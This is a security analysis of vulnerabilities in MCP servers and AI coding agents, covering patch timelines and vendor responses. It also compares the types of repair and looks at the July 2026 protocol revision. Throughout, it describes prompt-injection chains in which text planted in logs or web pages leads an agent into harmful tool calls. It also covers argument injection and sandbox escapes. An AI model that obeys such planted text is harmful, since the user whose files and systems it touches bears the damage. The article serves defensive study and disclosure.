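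A list of permitted commands, one of OX Security's proposed repairs, can be bypassed, as its own research showed. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had such a list, and OX Security got around it by using an option of a permitted program, which is argument injection again. OX Security also suggested letting users choose only from complete commands that the developer has written in advance. This would be much safer, but users could no longer add servers of their own choosing.

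The security policy of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project gives some support to the argument about shared design. It says that many vulnerabilities come from patterns common to several of the project's SDKs, so the maintainers coordinate their fixes. It also says that the SDKs don't protect a host application and a local server from each other if one of them is malicious. In the chains that begin with planted text, neither is malicious, but the host application passes a value supplied by the attacker to the server.

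The attacks on editors are the best evidence that the risk comes from the combination of tools rather than from MCP. Kiro's agent wrote the attacker's task with a built-in file tool, so even a perfect version of MCP would not have stopped the attack. The agent could read an untrusted page and write files that the editor acts on. Any agent that can do both carries the same risk, whichever protocol connects its tools.

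MCP's developers are discussing labels that would mark data as trusted or sensitive, according to the Model Context Protocol's security group page. A host application could use such a label to ask Mia before text from a log leads to a change in her cluster. That might also have helped in the LayerX case. But the git server would still have to check whether a version name was really an option.

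## How quickly and how completely were the flaws patched?

Security researchers often give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic took 93 days to fix its filesystem server and 176 to fix its git server. The table adds other cases with known dates for both the first report and the final fix.

| Flaw | First report | Final fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, CurXecute | 7 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 25 |
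| OpenCode, sign-in flaw | 29 August 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 30 |
| Claude's Chrome, iMessage and Notes extensions | 3 July 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 56 |
| Filesystem server, both flaws | 30 March 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 93 |
| Git server, all three flaws | 24 June 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 176 |
| Cursor's editor on Windows | 14 December 2025 | 13 July 2026 | 211 |

The git server's developers wrote the last fix on 17 December and released it the next day. AWS fixed the flaw in Kiro, which isn't in the table, within 120 days of the report. Kalendarov and colleagues reported it on 2 February 2026, and AWS announced the fix on 2 June.

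The first patches for CurXecute and aws-mcp-server took only a day or two, but neither seems to have completed the repair.

A later release can also undo a fix. Claude Code used to run git in a new project before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic stopped this in November 2025, but the security company Manifold found the same behaviour in a version from June 2026, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic then fixed it again. An automated test for the old behaviour would probably have caught its return.

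### Why did Anthropic first turn the git report away?

Cyata's first report, sent on 24 June 2025, covered the unenforced repository limit and the tool that could create a repository anywhere. Together, these flaws let an agent read private files into the model's context. A day later Anthropic marked the report as informative, which meant that it saw no security impact.

Cyata's researchers then looked for more direct harm. On 6 July they sent a second report describing the option flaw and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

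The limit flaw was the same in June and July. The main difference was that Cyata could now show an attacker destroying files and running code. This demonstration very likely changed Anthropic's decision, but a new flaw in the second report may also have contributed, and Anthropic has not published its reasons.

Companies have some reason to judge reports this way. They receive a great many, and a working attack is hard to dispute. The worst outcome in the first report was a private file appearing in a conversation, and an attacker would have needed another tool to get the file out of it.

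The server did not stay in the one repository its user had restricted it to, which was a fault whether or not an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic marked Cyata's report as informative, then six days later, on 1 July, released a fix for a very similar fault in the filesystem server. If a vendor acts only on demonstrated harm, researchers have to build a dangerous attack to get a broken limit fixed, and a less persistent team might have given up in June.

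The rejection accounts for only about a month of the delay. Another 98 days passed between the acceptance and the last fix, although the repairs were small. The creation flaw was fixed sooner, in a September release, but its official record didn't appear until December.

### What does each kind of repair change?

Developers repaired the flaws at different points in the chain:

| Repair | Example | What it stops | What it leaves open |
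|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the argument | filesystem server's new path check | a harmful value reaching the file system | any value the check gets wrong |
| Remove the shell | iPhone simulator server | a value starting a second command | dangerous options of the intended program |
| Remove the tool | git server's tool for creating repositories | the tool call itself | other tools that can do the same thing |
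| Require approval for sensitive files | Kiro's settings and tasks | a write that the user hasn't agreed to | files missing from the list, and users who agree without reading |
| Isolate the server | container holding one project | harm to the rest of the computer | harm to whatever is in the container |

Validation disrupts users the least, because the tool can still do everything it was meant to do. But it is easy to get wrong, as the three rounds of repairs to the git server's boundary showed.

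Removing the shell is more dependable because the developer doesn't have to foresee which characters are dangerous. It prevents command injection in that call completely. But the Kubernetes server's later flaws involved options that `kubectl` accepted without any shell.

Removing a tool prevents its misuse, but the agent may be able to do the same thing another way. For example, an agent in a code editor can often run terminal commands, and one short command creates a git repository.

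User approval comes between the model's decision and the action, earlier in the chain than isolation. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend requiring it for file, shell and network actions in general. That would have given users a chance to stop most of the chains, but Kiro's narrower rule seems better because people are more likely to read approval requests when they are rare.

Isolation also limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet. Kalendarov and colleagues suggest running coding agents in a temporary virtual machine or a cloud environment, without access keys or cloud accounts. Users of the AWS and Kubernetes servers can't fully follow that advice, because those servers need credentials to work.

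A sandbox also has to cover every program that acts on the agent's files. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-26268 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) lists Cursor's git settings flaw as a sandbox escape because git ran commands outside the sandbox.

None of the server patches stops the injection itself. Suppose Mia updates her Kubernetes server, and someone plants instructions in her website's log. A command hidden in a namespace will no longer run on her laptop. But the model may still follow the planted instructions, and it could reduce her website to zero running copies with a valid tool call. To prevent that, she would have to approve such changes herself or give the agent an account that can't make them.

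For a server that doesn't need credentials, the best combination of fixes seems to be removing the shell and adding isolation, because neither relies on a list of everything an attacker might try.

### Which reports did vendors decline?

Cymulate's account of the Kiro flaw also covers four reports about other products on Windows. All four concern an untrusted search path, a weakness in how a program finds other programs that it needs. By early June 2026, none of the four had a confirmed fix:

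| Product | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | January | Google accepted it as valid but had released no patch | none reported |
| Cursor's command-line agent | February | closed as informative | findings that need a malicious program "lack an attack vector" |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | February | GitHub paid a reward and lowered the severity to low | the behaviour "may not be changed immediately" |
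| Codex desktop app | March | OpenAI closed it as not applicable | an attacker who can replace a program remotely already has access to the system |

Cursor and OpenAI both argued that the attack should not count because it begins only after a hostile program is on the victim's computer. This is a normal limit for a vendor to set, since no code editor can protect someone who downloads and runs a stranger's program.

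The argument is weaker for a project folder. Developers often open strangers' projects just to read them, which is why editors ask whether to trust a folder. Kalendarov and colleagues told Cursor that its answer ignored part of their report, but got no reply. OpenAI reviewed their objection and kept its decision.

GitHub paid for the finding, which makes its response more a judgement about priority than a rejection of the report. But GitHub doesn't publish low-severity reports, so its users would not have heard about the problem from the company.

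Most of this comes from Cymulate, which sells simulations of these attacks and so has a commercial reason to present them as urgent. The vendors may have explained more fully in private.

The security company Mindgard reported a flaw of the same kind in Cursor's Windows editor in December 2025. According to Cyber Security News, Cursor first treated it as out of scope, on the grounds that customers are responsible for the repositories they open. Mindgard writes that repeated requests for an update got no meaningful answer. Cursor later told reporters that it had fixed the flaw on 13 July 2026. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the fix came shortly before Mindgard published its findings.

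Cursor made that repair to the editor, not to the command-line agent covered in Cymulate's report. Still, it shows that Cursor was willing to fix this kind of problem after first declining to treat it as a flaw.

OpenAI's position also looks less absolute than it did in March. At the start of September, it published three CVEs for a different Codex flaw that let settings inside a received project run commands. Those attacks also need a hostile project folder. It is unclear whether any of the four vendors has since fixed the flaw Cymulate reported.

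In July, Cursor fixed a flaw described in another report about its command-line agent, but oddly closed the report as informative. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the flaw let a cloned project run a command before the user had decided whether to trust it. Manifold reported it on 20 July with a sample project and a recording. Three days later, Cursor released a build that asked the user about trust before running the command, and it closed the report six days after that.

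Cursor's reasons were that the victim had to clone or open an attacker's repository, and that the report had not demonstrated a way around workspace trust. Manifold replied that people use the product to work on cloned repositories, and that Cursor had published an advisory in 2025 for a similar flaw with the same precondition. Manifold also seems right about the second reason, because a command that runs before the user is asked to trust the workspace has already bypassed that check. Manifold also says that a related weakness in the sandbox remains.

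So "informative" doesn't reliably mean that the vendor left the flaw alone. It may only mean that the vendor won't announce the repair.

### Why does a patch need an advisory?

On 19 October 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub. OpenCode's makers had fixed the flaw three weeks earlier without announcing it. The attacker had to control a remote MCP server that the developer using OpenCode had added to it, and the attack did not involve planted text.

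When a developer signs in to such a server, the server supplies the address of the sign-in page. On Windows, OpenCode passed that address to a package that opens a browser. The package put the address into a shell command without escaping it, so part of the address could run as a command. Anthropic's Chrome extension had previously contained much the same flaw with AppleScript.

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that Anomaly described the change as a refactor, which normally means tidying code without changing what it does. Anomaly published no advisory and requested no CVE number.

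Vulnerability scanners compare installed software versions with lists of versions known to be unsafe, so they miss a flaw that has no entry on those lists. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Pillar's warning that, without such an entry, companies may not know they need to upgrade. The release notes also gave readers no reason to upgrade quickly.

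Anomaly's reason was that servers a user chooses to add are "outside our trust boundary". That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for what a server's tools do, but it is harder to defend here, because somebody who signs in to a remote service has not agreed to let it run programs on their laptop. The Hacker News also notes that a legitimate server can be taken over later, or its domain can pass to a new owner.

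Someone reported the risk in the browser package to its developers in 2023, and version 11 fixed it, but OpenCode kept using an older version. A fix in a shared package has to reach the agent's developers and then its users, and it can stall at either stage if nobody knows it matters. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* warns about the same problem in packages that open a browser.

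The package update fixed the flaw. OpenCode also began checking that the address was an ordinary web address, but that check alone would not have stopped the attack, because an ordinary web address could carry it. Pillar advises developers to start the browser without a shell, which would have prevented the flaw with any version of the package.

Withholding an advisory probably gave users a little protection in the first days, since an advisory tells attackers where to look. The protection was limited because OpenCode's code is public, and a capable attacker could have found the flaw by comparing two versions. It was probably very small after Pillar's post, when attackers knew about the flaw but scanners still did not detect it.

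In a post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a user asks the company to confirm which version fixed the Windows flaw in its editor, explaining that most companies' security reviews won't accept press coverage in place of a statement from the vendor. MITRE's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-63093*, cites an advisory from the security company VulnCheck and includes only a general link to Cursor's website.

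The official records for two of the git server's flaws listed the fix as an upgrade to a version that seems never to have existed.

### How many people installed the patches?

There seems to be no published figure for how widely the fixes for any of these flaws were adopted. Beber writes that many people adopted the repaired filesystem server soon after its release, but gives no number.

Local servers are hard to count. Researchers can scan the internet for servers that respond. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 exposed MCP services. But a server on a user's laptop that talks only to their desktop assistant would not show up in such a scan. Download counts can show that people are fetching a new version, but not how many laptops still run the old one.

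The usual set-up probably helps a little, because Beber's sample configuration for the filesystem server doesn't specify a version, so a new installation gets the current release. But a computer that already has the server may keep using its stored copy, and someone who chose a specific version will stay on it until they change it. Some people are probably still running the flawed versions, but nobody can say how many.

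### Did the July 2026 revision of MCP help?

The largest revision of MCP so far came out on 28 July 2026, but it changes very little about how local servers handle arguments. Most of it is for servers that run on the internet. It removes the sessions that tied an application to one copy of a server and tightens the rules for signing in. The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no new rule for checking the values in a tool call and no change to how the software kits start local servers, which OX Security had criticised in April.

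Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and to users' computers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a similar view from the internet company Akamai. The description is fair for remote servers that relied on sessions. The revision changed little about who checks a local server's arguments, because the protocol had always left those checks to the server's developer.

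Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model an identifier, such as the number of an open browser window, and the model passes it back as an argument. Kale warns that planted text could supply a false identifier. Developers should therefore check identifiers as they would any other argument.

Developers can now also write more detailed schemas. For example, a schema can require one argument only when another has a certain value, according to an earlier post by Model Context Protocol (2026). This might rule out a few strange tool calls, but a schema can't show where a symbolic link leads or how git will interpret a version name.

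The revision deprecates Roots, a feature through which the host application tells a server which folders to work in. This could make matters worse if developers handle the change carelessly. Roots will keep working for at least a year. The suggested replacements include tool arguments and the server's own configuration. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for users of the Python kit, tells developers to take paths "as ordinary tool arguments".

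A file path can be passed as an argument, provided the server checks it against a limit set elsewhere. If the limit is also an argument, the model chooses its own limit, and planted text can influence that choice. Cursor's sandbox had this flaw when the model could choose which folder a command was allowed to write to. A developer who replaces Roots should put the folder limit in the server's configuration, where a tool call can't change it.
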